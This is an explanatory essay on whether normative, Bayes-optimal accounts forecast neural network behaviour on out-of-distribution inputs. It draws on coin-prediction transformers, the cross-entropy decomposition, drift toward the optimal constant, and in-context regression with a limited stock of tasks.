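# Whether normative explanations predict neural network behaviour out of distribution

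## What is a normative explanation of a neural network, and what counts as a forecast?

A normative explanation of a neural network derives the network's behaviour from the best solution to the problem it was trained to solve, and treats the network as an approximation to that solution. A mechanistic explanation derives the same behaviour from the network's internal parts and how they interact. Researchers who study artificial networks borrowed both ideas from the study of minds and brains. The difference matters most on inputs unlike those in training. Nobody can check all such inputs beforehand, so anyone who relies on a network to handle them needs an explanation that forecasts what it will do.

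A very small network can show the two kinds side by side. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, a program drew a bias, meaning the coin's probability of landing on one rather than zero, and tossed that coin 257 times. The network received the tosses so far, but never the bias, and gave a probability for the next toss. Each network had two layers and 116,736 weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, and was trained on 1.28 million sequences. The training distribution is the distribution these sequences come from. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a score for each prediction, which here is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the toss that came up. A fifty-fifty guess gives a loss of one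 bit, and a confident wrong answer gives a loss of many bits.

What is the best possible prediction? Before the first toss, the only guide to the bias is the distribution from which the program draws it, the prior. In one version of the experiment the bias was 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. Tosses shift those odds by Bayes' rule, and the updated distribution is the posterior. Suppose a sequence opens one, one, zero. The 0.8 coin produces this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.032, so the posterior is 0.8 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second; *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) works through the same sum with letters in place of digits. The best prediction averages the two coins by those weights, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A predictor that does this at every step is the Bayes-optimal predictor: under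 the training distribution, no predictor with access to the same tosses has a lower expected loss. In the other version of the experiment the bias could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal density, and the average reduces to

$$\frac{n_1+1}{n+2}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of ones among $n$ tosses. After one, one, zero this gives 0.60. The tosses are the same and the ideal differs, because the prior does.

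That is already a complete normative explanation, although it contains nothing about layers. It covers the prediction at every point in every sequence. It also covers in-context learning, which is improvement from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Here the examples are tosses, and more of them sharpen the posterior.

A mechanistic explanation of the same network describes what its layers do. Attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and feed-forward layers transform the information at each position. Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that attention accumulates the counts and that the feed-forward layers learn the map from counts to a probability. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) sketches a similar mechanism, in which attention pools the tosses with little regard to order and a feed-forward readout approximates the formula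 above, possibly with other constants in place of the one and the two.

The closest case that somebody has traced involves a slightly richer task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences that move between ten states. They recorded what each component passes to each later one, replaced one of these signals at a time with its average over a batch, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that affect the predictions make up a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Early in training the circuit is short. The first attention layer averages almost evenly over the sequence, which gives the frequency of each state, and the first feed-forward layer turns these frequencies directly into a prediction.

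Suppose the coin network now receives tosses of a coin with bias 0.4. This is a distribution shift, because the inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, and such inputs are called out of distribution. If the training coins all had bias 0.2 or 0.8, the ideal predictor's posterior concentrates on 0.2, the closer fit, and its prediction stays there however long the sequence runs. Its regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true bias, approaches 0.151 bits per toss. Feder and Urbanke ran the trained network on 4,096 such sequences, and its regret followed the same course. The largest difference was 0.039 bits, after 97 tosses, where the network's regret was lower than the ideal's. The network from the other version, whose prior includes 0.4, stayed within 0.009 bits of its own ideal.

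The mechanistic sketch gives no number for this coin because it doesn't specify what the feed-forward layers do with counts that training seldom produced. This coin's counts are among them. A hundred tosses of the 0.2 coin give about 20 ones, and 40 ones would be five standard deviations above that. A complete circuit analysis that read the learned map from counts to probabilities off the weights would supply the number. So the comparison between the two kinds of explanation depends a good deal on how complete each one is.

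### From Marr and Anderson to interpretability

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we need to analyse an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what a solution looks like. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps used to reach a solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. Its computation is addition, its algorithm might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and its physical parts might be gears or silicon. Marr advised starting at the computational level, much as someone studying bird flight should start with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

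The psychologist John Anderson turned the top level into a procedure for making predictions. His rational analysis (Anderson, 1991, *Is human cognition adaptive?*) derives behaviour from the statistical structure of the environment, without assuming any structure of the mind. The analyst specifies the system's goal, models the environment to which it is adapted, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, and derives the optimal behaviour. The analyst then compares the predictions with data and, if they don't match, repeats the process.

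When this procedure is applied to a human mind, both the goal and the claim that anything optimised for it are conjectures. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), who sort explanations into those that answer "what", "how" and "why" in *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience*, point out that normative explanations assume an underlying process of optimisation, and that evolution does not guarantee an optimum. Neural networks fit the assumption of optimisation better, because people write down the training objective and an optimiser pushes the weights towards it. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) mainly argue for starting at the computational level on the grounds that the objective is the one thing about a large model that its makers understand well. However, an optimiser with finite data and a particular architecture may stop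 short of the optimum, and Levenstein and colleagues expect such constraints to have their own effects on the result.

Machine-learning researchers took up the framework slowly. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) proposed Marr's levels as a common vocabulary for the field. In 2024, He and colleagues still found that most interpretability research was at the level of implementation and some at the algorithmic level, while the computational level was "relatively underexplored". The dominant programme, mechanistic interpretability, works from the bottom up, looking for features (interpretable internal representations) and the circuits that connect them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explicitly used Anderson's method. Earlier work had described what strategies transformers use in context, when each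 appears and how the network implements it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues asked why a network learns those strategies at all, and answered with a model that predicts the network's outputs throughout training without access to its weights. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a general overview, uses Marr's levels to organise its account of how people explain these systems.

### Three claims about one network

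Calling the coin network Bayesian can mean that its outputs match the ideal on the training distribution, that they also match it on other distributions, or that the network computes the ideal internally. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The match in training is the easiest to establish. The network with the two-valued prior had an excess loss of 0.0017 bits (standard error 0.0013) summed over 256 predictions, and the other network's excess loss was indistinguishable from zero. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses a similar standard on small tasks with known posteriors, comparing the uncertainty in the network's predictions with the exact value at every position.

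Matching the ideal in training does not guarantee a match elsewhere. A network could give the ideal answer for every count that training coins commonly produce and nonsense for the rest. Its training loss would be almost as low as the ideal's, but it would be useless on the 0.4 coin. The real network did far better than that, but its agreement with the ideal weakened as the test moved further from training. When the coin switched from bias 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, both the ideal and the network adapted slowly, as forecast. The forecast was somewhat wrong about the size of the delay, and at one point the network's regret was again lower than the ideal's, this time by 0.174 bits.

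A device can make Bayesian predictions without representing a posterior internally. The rule $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ equals an average over all possible biases, weighted by their posterior, but applying it takes only two additions and a division. Feder and Urbanke state that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". Wei (2025), in the talk abstract *Bayes-filtered transformers*, goes further and says that an ideally trained transformer of this sort is Bayesian by construction although it never explicitly represents a posterior. An analyst can even attribute a posterior to a network from its outputs alone, without locating one in the weights. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) does this for a two-layer coin predictor. The paper has the predictor extend a prompt of 32 tosses with 450 of its own, repeats this a thousand times, and compares the spread of implied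 biases with the exact posterior.

Evidence of what a network computes internally has to come from examining its internals, and some such evidence exists. In 45 small transformers that had to infer a hidden common cause, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found that the attention block takes an approximate average of the two observed tokens, and that a coordinate tracking the belief appears directly after the block. In the two-coin task, there is little difference between counting and inferring anyway. The prediction depends only on the number of ones minus the number of zeros, and that difference, multiplied by a constant, is the logarithm of the posterior odds, so whether a network that stores the difference "has" a posterior is partly a matter of definition.

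A forecast about unfamiliar inputs is correct if the network's behaviour matches the ideal on those inputs, whatever its internals. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic models of thought can explain behaviour even when quite different machinery approximates it. Findings about the internals are still relevant to the forecast. Levenstein and colleagues note that a mechanistic model supports predictions wherever the same processes operate, including circumstances beyond the data used to calibrate it. For example, there is reason to expect the formula's answer at 40 ones in 100 if the coin network applies one general formula to its counts, but not if it has fitted a curve to the common counts.

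### What makes a forecast a fair test

A forecast has to be fixed before anyone measures the behaviour. This requirement is especially easy to break with normative accounts, because rational analysis ends by allowing the analyst to revise the account. When behaviour differs from the optimum, the analyst can blame the limits of the machinery, or redefine the goal or the environment until the optimum fits. Cognitive scientists have long disputed how much damage this freedom does. Suppose a network answers 0.64 after one, one, zero. Neither prior from the coin experiment gives that number, but an equal mixture of the two does. An analyst who picks the mixture after seeing the answer has fitted the network's behaviour rather than forecast it. The revised ideal may well be correct, but showing that requires a new measurement.

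Feder and Urbanke followed the stricter practice in one of their tests, which used a more complicated source than coins. They chose three target levels of regret, drew fresh sequences, and saved all the ideal's predictions before running the transformer on those sequences. They then compared how many tokens the ideal and the transformer needed to reach each target. Six of the twelve comparisons agreed exactly, and the other six differed by one step on the grid of lengths tested. The predictions were fixed in advance, but the sequences came from the training distribution, so the test did not cover behaviour out of distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues used a looser method. They fitted three free parameters on some training conditions and predicted the others, so their result is a forecast for the conditions left out and a fit for the rest.

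The forecast must also be specific enough that a result could prove it wrong. "The network will do worse on unfamiliar coins" is consistent with nearly any result. The forecast that regret levels off near 0.151 bits would have been wrong if the network had used the observed proportion of ones as its prediction, because the regret of such a network approaches zero on any coin.

That copying rule is also a baseline, a simple alternative that the forecast has to outperform. Without a baseline, even close agreement between forecast and behaviour may mean little. In another of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each token combined two independent sequences, and the rules behind one or both changed midway. For the ideal, two changes add exactly twice as much expected regret as one. In the case they report, the transformer came close to this ratio, with one change adding 0.173 bits to its regret and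 two adding 0.350. But they point out that any predictor that treats the two sequences separately and in the same way shows this doubling. The result is therefore good evidence that the network keeps the sequences apart, but weak evidence that it weighs hypotheses as Bayes' rule does. Gibson and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a network on many different chains. Its outputs were close to two different ideals because both ideals were close to a uniform guess. When the question is whether an ideal gives better forecasts than a circuit, the circuit description is another baseline, and whoever proposes it has to commit to a prediction on the same terms.

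A forecast can be about what a network will output, or only about whether the output will be correct. For the 0.4 coin after many tosses, the ideal forecasts an output of about 0.2, and the size of the error follows from that. The output can't be inferred from the size of the error, because an output of 0.63 would give roughly the same loss. On the training distribution, a predictor can match the ideal's expected loss only if its outputs match too. This no longer holds after a distribution shift, so agreement in regret on the 0.4 coin is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement in the predicted probabilities would be.

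Forecasts drawn from a language model's objective have often been about whether its answers will be correct. Ku and colleagues describe earlier work that inferred from next-word prediction that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. For example, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The forecast is about when GPT-4 will tend to miscount, not which wrong number it will write.

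## What does the training objective settle about inputs the network never saw?

The coin network's ideal rests on a claim about averages: over the training distribution, no predictor has a lower expected loss. A short derivation shows which inputs this claim covers. Let $x$ be an input (for the coin network, the tosses so far), $y$ the outcome to predict, $p$ the training distribution and $q$ the network's predictions. The loss on one example is $-\log_2 q(y\mid x)$. Its expected value, the cross-entropy, splits into two terms:

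$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[-\log_2 q(y\mid x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the average entropy of the outcome, the loss that even the ideal predictor incurs because tosses are random. Nothing about the network affects it. The second is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences,

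$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

which give the expected number of extra bits lost by predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. A divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Minimizing cross-entropy is therefore the same thing as minimizing the average divergence from the true conditional distribution. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) proved this for in-context learning, where $x$ holds a set of examples together with a query. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, argue from the same identity that when a network rarely sees an example twice, we should think of training as approximating that conditional distribution.

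The expected loss weights each input's divergence by how often the input occurs in training. For the network trained on coins with bias 0.2 and 0.8, the ideal answer after one, one, zero is 0.68. An answer of 0.60 would add 0.020 bits of loss each time, and 8% of training sequences begin this way, so this mistake would add 0.0016 bits to the expected loss. The network's estimated excess loss over all 256 predictions was only 0.0017 bits, so if the estimate is right, its answer here can't be much further from 0.68 than 0.60 is.

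At the minimum, the divergence is zero for every input with positive training probability. The ideal is therefore unique on the support, except that with continuous inputs, predictors that minimise the loss may differ on a set of total probability zero. Off the support, the ideal is undefined because $p(y\mid x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$ is zero divided by zero, and changing $q$ there does not affect the loss.

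Reaching the minimum takes unlimited data, a network that can represent the ideal and an optimiser that finds it. Müller and colleagues show that a network may be unable to represent the ideal even for coin tosses. They gave a transformer only heads, and its prediction for the next toss was the same however many heads it saw. Attention takes weighted averages, and this transformer had no information about position, so it could not distinguish ten identical examples from one.

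### Fresh draws, rare inputs and inputs outside the support

"Inputs the network never saw" covers three rather different situations. In the mildest, the input is a fresh draw from the training distribution. There are $2^{257}$ possible coin sequences and the network trained on 1.28 million, so practically every full-length test sequence is new to it. The expected loss in the derivation is an average over just such draws, so the ideal applies with full force. (If a network goes over a small dataset many times, a low loss on that dataset doesn't guarantee a low loss on fresh draws, and there is a further gap to close.)

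An input can also come from another source and still have positive training probability. A 0.2 coin can produce any finite sequence of zeros and ones, so the test with the 0.4 coin was out of distribution but within the training support. The ideal has a definite value for every such sequence, but training puts less pressure on the network to match it when the sequence is improbable.

Finally, the training distribution may give the input zero probability. For the coin network, examples would be a third symbol or a sequence of a thousand tosses. The rule $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ gives a number for the thousand tosses, but the training loss includes no term for a sequence of that length. An analyst who uses that number relies on a reasonable assumption that isn't part of the objective, namely that long sequences continue the way short ones do.

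How weak is the pressure on rare inputs? Let $e$ be the network's excess loss and $A$ a set of inputs with total training probability $m$. Divergences are never negative, so the inputs in $A$ cannot contribute more than the whole excess:

$$m\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\mid x\in A\right]\le e\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\mid x\in A\right]\le\frac{e}{m}$$

A network can reach this limit if it is perfect everywhere else. If its excess loss is 0.001 bits and the set makes up one millionth of the training distribution, its average divergence on the set can be 1,000 bits. For comparison, a network that gives an outcome a one in a thousand chance has a loss of about ten bits when that outcome occurs.

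The numbers for the coin network are similar. The 0.4 coin gives between 40 and 60 ones in its first hundred tosses slightly more than half the time. For the two training coins the probability is about 3.6 in a million, so perhaps four or five of the 1.28 million training sequences were of this kind. An excess loss of 0.0017 bits is therefore compatible with an average divergence of about 470 bits on these sequences at the next toss. The network stayed far closer to the ideal than this, since its regret on the 0.4 coin was always within 0.039 bits of the ideal's. The ideal's forecast was right, but the low training loss can't explain why. A more likely explanation is an inductive bias, which means that the architecture and training favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Here they would favour functions that vary smoothly with the counts.

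A guarantee for inputs that were rare in training has to limit how much more probable they become at test. If the test distribution makes no input more than $C$ times as probable as training does, the expected divergence at test is at most $C\times e$. Under the 0.4 coin, a particular sequence with 40 ones in a hundred tosses is about 70,000 times as probable as it was in training, and the factor grows exponentially with length. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) also concludes that "the same input support does not mean a small shift", but for a different objective, one that shapes a network's internal representations. In its finite model, where the training distribution covers every input, classifiers that are exactly optimal in training make no errors on the new distribution, but representations arbitrarily close to the optimum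 can still support unreliable predictions there.

The size of the excess loss also doesn't show where the network diverges from the ideal. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), which studies how pretraining prepares language models for later training, points out that even a learner that generalizes well will fail to cover some responses, which can contribute heavily to the KL divergence. A network may therefore have a large excess loss while staying close to the ideal on nearly all inputs, or a tiny one while doing very badly on a few rare inputs.

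In *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recover small images from noisy, blurred or partly masked versions, and derived a formula for the ideal output. The loss was squared error, for which the same decomposition holds with the average outcome in place of the full distribution. The training inputs contained Gaussian noise, which gives every possible input some density, so unfamiliar pictures are rare rather than outside the support. The networks matched the formula less closely as the density of the input fell. The researchers also tested networks trained on faces with a dataset of other objects. Network and formula still gave very similar images under heavy noise, which spreads the training density more widely. Under light noise the match was worse but still fairly good. Müller and colleagues report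 a comparable decline for transformers that fit curves to examples.

However, the formula that did this well on unfamiliar images combines the training objective with facts about the architecture. For a finite training set, the unrestricted optimum of the loss outputs a weighted average of whole training images, so it would restore a picture of a truck as a blend of faces. The formula predicts the networks' outputs because it is the optimum among only those functions that treat all positions in the image alike and compute each pixel from a small patch around it, as these networks do by construction. Smoothing the formula, to imitate the networks' tendency to learn smooth functions, improved the match further.

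### A hundred networks trained on two inputs

Outside the support of the training data, the objective defines no ideal output to compare a network with, but we can test whether networks trained the same way agree with each other. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Every training example was either the input 0 with label 0 or the input 1 with label 1. All the networks predicted well on both inputs, but each behaved differently in between, so knowing the data and the loss would not have been enough to predict a particular network's output at 0.5.

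Then they repeated the experiment with a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) added to the training inputs, and the networks became much more predictable over the whole interval. The noise gives every point in it positive density, so an ideal now exists there. By Bayes' rule the probability of label 1 at input $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(x-0.5)}}$$

a steep step that climbs from 0.7% at 0.45 to 99.3% at 0.55.

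Only about three in 100,000 noisy inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so although the density there is positive, the loss enforces the step itself very weakly. Inputs around 0.2 and 0.8 are far more common, and they constrain the networks on both sides of the step. A network biased towards smooth functions then has few ways to connect the two sides. The experiment is good evidence that broader training data makes behaviour easier to forecast, but it doesn't separate the effect of the density at 0.5 from the effect of examples nearby.

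Müller and colleagues conclude that extrapolation outside the support is typically unreliable, and advise adding varied training data to avoid it. They note that an architecture that treats shifted copies of an input alike will still behave predictably on shifted inputs that had zero probability in training. In practice, then, the support is larger than the training distribution alone implies, by an amount that depends on the network. Another limit is that the disagreement between seeds was shown with one-dimensional inputs, although larger networks can also fit the same data by different rules.

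### Drift towards the best constant

In networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as photographs, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a good deal more order. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to approach one fixed output, and that output was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the prediction that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

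$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. With cross-entropy the best constant is the frequency of each label in the training data, and with squared error it is the average label. The third loss they used trains a network to output a mean and a variance, and there the best constant is the average label together with the full spread of the labels.

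They tested the idea on eight datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers. Classifiers trained on photographs received sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Networks that estimate age from a face received blurred faces. A text model trained on product reviews received reviews by other users. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, then averaged the probability it gave that each test input was a test input. This score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The networks' predictions were closer to the best constant when the score was higher, and this trend held fairly consistently across losses and architectures.

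The score has weaknesses, some of which Kang and colleagues discuss. A batch of training images that all share one feature would score as a large shift because it is easy to tell from the rest, even though the network handles such images well. For the reviews, they amplified the shift by keeping only misclassified test examples, which makes that dataset weaker evidence than the others. There is also a simpler explanation for the classifiers' results. If a classifier's raw outputs shrink towards zero, it gives every class the same probability, which happens to be the best constant prediction when the classes are balanced. The networks that output a variance are evidence against this explanation, because their predicted variance rose with the shift.

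Kang and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the network's weights and biases. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a set of numbers that doesn't depend on the input. The researchers found that features from training inputs lie mostly in the few directions on which the weight matrix acts strongly. Features from unfamiliar inputs lie in those directions less, so they come out smaller, and this shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Near the end of the network, the biases dominate. To isolate the biases' effect, the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero and ran the remaining layers, which produced an output close to the best constant.

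They also proved parts of this account for simplified networks. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of the type they analysed, training drives each weight matrix towards a single direction, and features not aligned with that direction shrink to almost nothing. If the final layer has a bias, training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. That sum matches the best constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, a condition they did not prove.

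Later findings conflict on how general the shrinking is. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also found that features of unfamiliar inputs gather near zero in networks trained with cross-entropy. But Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 image classifiers of various designs in *Mahalanobis++* and report that the pattern doesn't hold generally. They trace the earlier reports mostly to simple networks with very long training. They measured features rather than the distance between predictions and the best constant, so their result is stronger evidence against the proposed mechanism than against the drift itself.

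Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. A digit classifier's predictions were further from the best constant on these images than on ordinary digits, even though the altered images were easy to distinguish from the training data. The second exception involved networks that estimate age. Blur moved their predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. In both exceptions, the internal features grew instead of shrinking.

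### Networks that diverge instead

An older result seems to contradict the drift altogether. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, computes a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost piece continues forever beyond the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences with networks of 64 hidden units that learn $x^2$ from inputs between −3 and 3. Above 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the line $6x-9$, so at 6 it gives about 27, where the true value is 36. Another of the paper's networks used GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU common in transformers. At inputs of 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000.

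The best constant for this problem is about 3, the average of $x^2$ over the training interval. It predicts these networks' outputs badly, and the error grows with distance from the training data. Rocha and colleagues also trained a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends. Far from the data, its predictions settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so a network that settles at a constant doesn't necessarily reach the best one.

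Rocha and colleagues accept both findings but attribute them to different kinds of network. They say divergence occurs in regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, which rescale the features inside a network to a standard size. Drift towards a constant occurs in networks that output probabilities, use normalization, or take inputs with very many dimensions. This is plausible, but it isn't clear how much each condition matters. Although probabilities can't exceed one, a classifier can still move towards certainty instead of towards the label frequencies, and Rocha and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident far from the data. Some of the networks that drifted in Kang and colleagues' experiments had unbounded outputs. When Kang and colleagues compared networks with and without normalization on two image datasets, features shrank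 in much the same way in both. That leaves the number of input dimensions as the strongest candidate.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analyse infinitely wide networks. The behaviour of these networks after training can be described exactly using a kernel, a function that gives the influence of each training input on the prediction at a new one. For any such network without normalization, some datasets make the expected prediction grow without limit. Their construction of these datasets needs training inputs that point in broadly similar directions, but in very many dimensions most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular. They add that the kernel is then roughly constant over a wide region, which would make predictions roughly constant too.

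One layer of normalization is enough to keep a network's expected prediction bounded for any dataset. In a test on real data, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on smaller proteins to predict a structural measurement and then applied them to larger ones. On proteins of familiar size, networks with normalization explained roughly 60% of the variance and networks without it roughly 58%. On the larger proteins, the figures were 50% and 31%. Both kinds of network had the same training objective, so someone reasoning from the objective alone would have to predict the same result for both.

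### Is the constant a normative forecast?

The loss and the labels determine the best constant, which gives the rule some predictive power. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer about an image, with 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming a class without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. If predictions drift towards the constant, the network should abstain more and more as images become less familiar, and it did on all four datasets they tried. An ordinary classifier performed about as well on familiar images and almost never abstained. Its low abstention rate was easy to predict, though, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training.

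*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) followed up with a harder test of the idea, on language models. The researchers trained a pretrained model further on multiple-choice questions, and called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct answer a low probability. In one version, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. That split is the best constant prediction for the unfamiliar part of the training data, whereas the best constant for the whole training set would have kept some probability on A and D.

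They then used rewards to change the default. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, a random guess among four options was the better blind policy, averaging −1.75, and the model increasingly guessed. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. The hypothesis predicts the direction of each result in advance, and the researchers tested it by changing the objective. Of the experiments on this rule, these come closest to a fair forecast. But the original rule, with its single constant for all the training data, would have been wrong about the B-and-C model. Choosing the right constant requires knowing which training examples the model can't connect to anything it learned earlier, and the loss function alone doesn't contain that information.

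The objective also doesn't determine when a network will fall back on the constant. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, even with normalization, some settings of the weights minimize the training loss and still give unbounded outputs on other inputs. Their guarantee holds only because they also analyse where gradient descent ends up from a random start. Kang and colleagues found that, for blurred faces, noisy faces and adversarial digits, the size of the internal features separated the cases where the rule worked from those where it failed. They looked at the features after seeing the predictions, so they were explaining the results rather than forecasting them, but somebody could measure the features on a new kind of corruption first and then predict which way the outputs will move.

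The best argument for treating the constant as an ideal, rather than a quirk of weights and biases, is that a sensible reasoner with no information about a case should fall back on the base rate. That argument applies to an image reduced almost entirely to noise, but not to a sketch of a dog, which still contains plenty of information about what it shows and is best labelled "dog". In Kang and colleagues' formal setup, the relation between inputs and labels is the same in training and test, so the base rate can't be the ideal when the input is still informative. To make it optimal, we have to assume a wider distribution in which unfamiliar inputs carry no information about their labels. We can't test that assumption against the training distribution, because it gives those inputs little or no probability.

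## Which distribution should define the ideal solution?

A prediction is optimal only relative to a distribution over which we average its errors. The ideals discussed so far used the training distribution, but an analyst can choose a different one. The chosen distribution is called the reference distribution. A network that learns many tasks has at least four candidates, and they define different ideal solutions even for the two-coin network.

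The narrowest choice is the finite training set of 1.28 million sequences. The predictor with the lowest possible loss on this set looks up the tosses so far and returns how often each outcome came next in the set. After fifty tosses, fewer than one training sequence in 300 shares its history with another, so on this set the predictor nearly always gives the correct next toss a probability of 1. It is undefined for histories that aren't in the set.

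A wider candidate is the training task mixture. A task is one source of data, here a coin, and the mixture picks a coin of bias 0.2 or 0.8 and then produces fresh tosses from it. The coin experiment used this mixture as its reference. The process that generated the tasks can be wider still. Feder and Urbanke chose their two biases by hand, but if a program had drawn them at random between 0 and 1 before training, that process would cover every bias, and its ideal solution would be the rule $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. The last candidate is the deployment distribution, which produces the inputs that the network receives in use. If these always come from the 0.4 coin, the best prediction is 0.4 from the first toss on.

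| Reference distribution | For the two-coin network | Probability of a one after 40 ones in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Finite training set | The 1.28 million sequences | Undefined, because this exact history almost certainly never occurred |
| Training task mixture | Bias 0.2 or 0.8, fresh tosses | 0.200 |
| Process that generated the tasks | Any bias from 0 to 1 (supposed) | 0.402 |
| Deployment distribution | Bias 0.4 only | 0.400 |

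Each predictor is optimal for its own reference distribution, so we can't predict from optimality alone which one a trained network will resemble. Most experiments compare the middle two, the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the training task mixture, so its prior covers only the training tasks. The generalizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the process that generated those tasks, so its prior also includes tasks absent from training.

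### Regression with a limited stock of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested these two predictions against each other in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each input $x$ is a vector drawn in the same way, and its target is $y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25. A sequence contains 16 inputs with their targets, all from one task, and the network predicts each target from its input and the pairs before it. The loss is the squared error.

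Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a normal distribution. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, picked at random, with fresh inputs and noise. The training task mixture therefore consists of only those $M$ vectors, while the process that generated the tasks is the normal distribution. For the main test, the researchers drew new vectors from the same normal distribution.

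Both ideals estimate $w$ from the examples so far and multiply the estimate by the new input. The memorizing predictor, which they call the discrete estimator, takes a weighted average of the vectors on the list:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-S_l/2\sigma^2}}\;w^{(i)},\qquad S_i=\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $S_i$ is the total squared misfit between task $i$ and the examples. A task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression,

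$$\hat w=\left(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ lists their targets. This is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero, and the list of training tasks doesn't appear in it.

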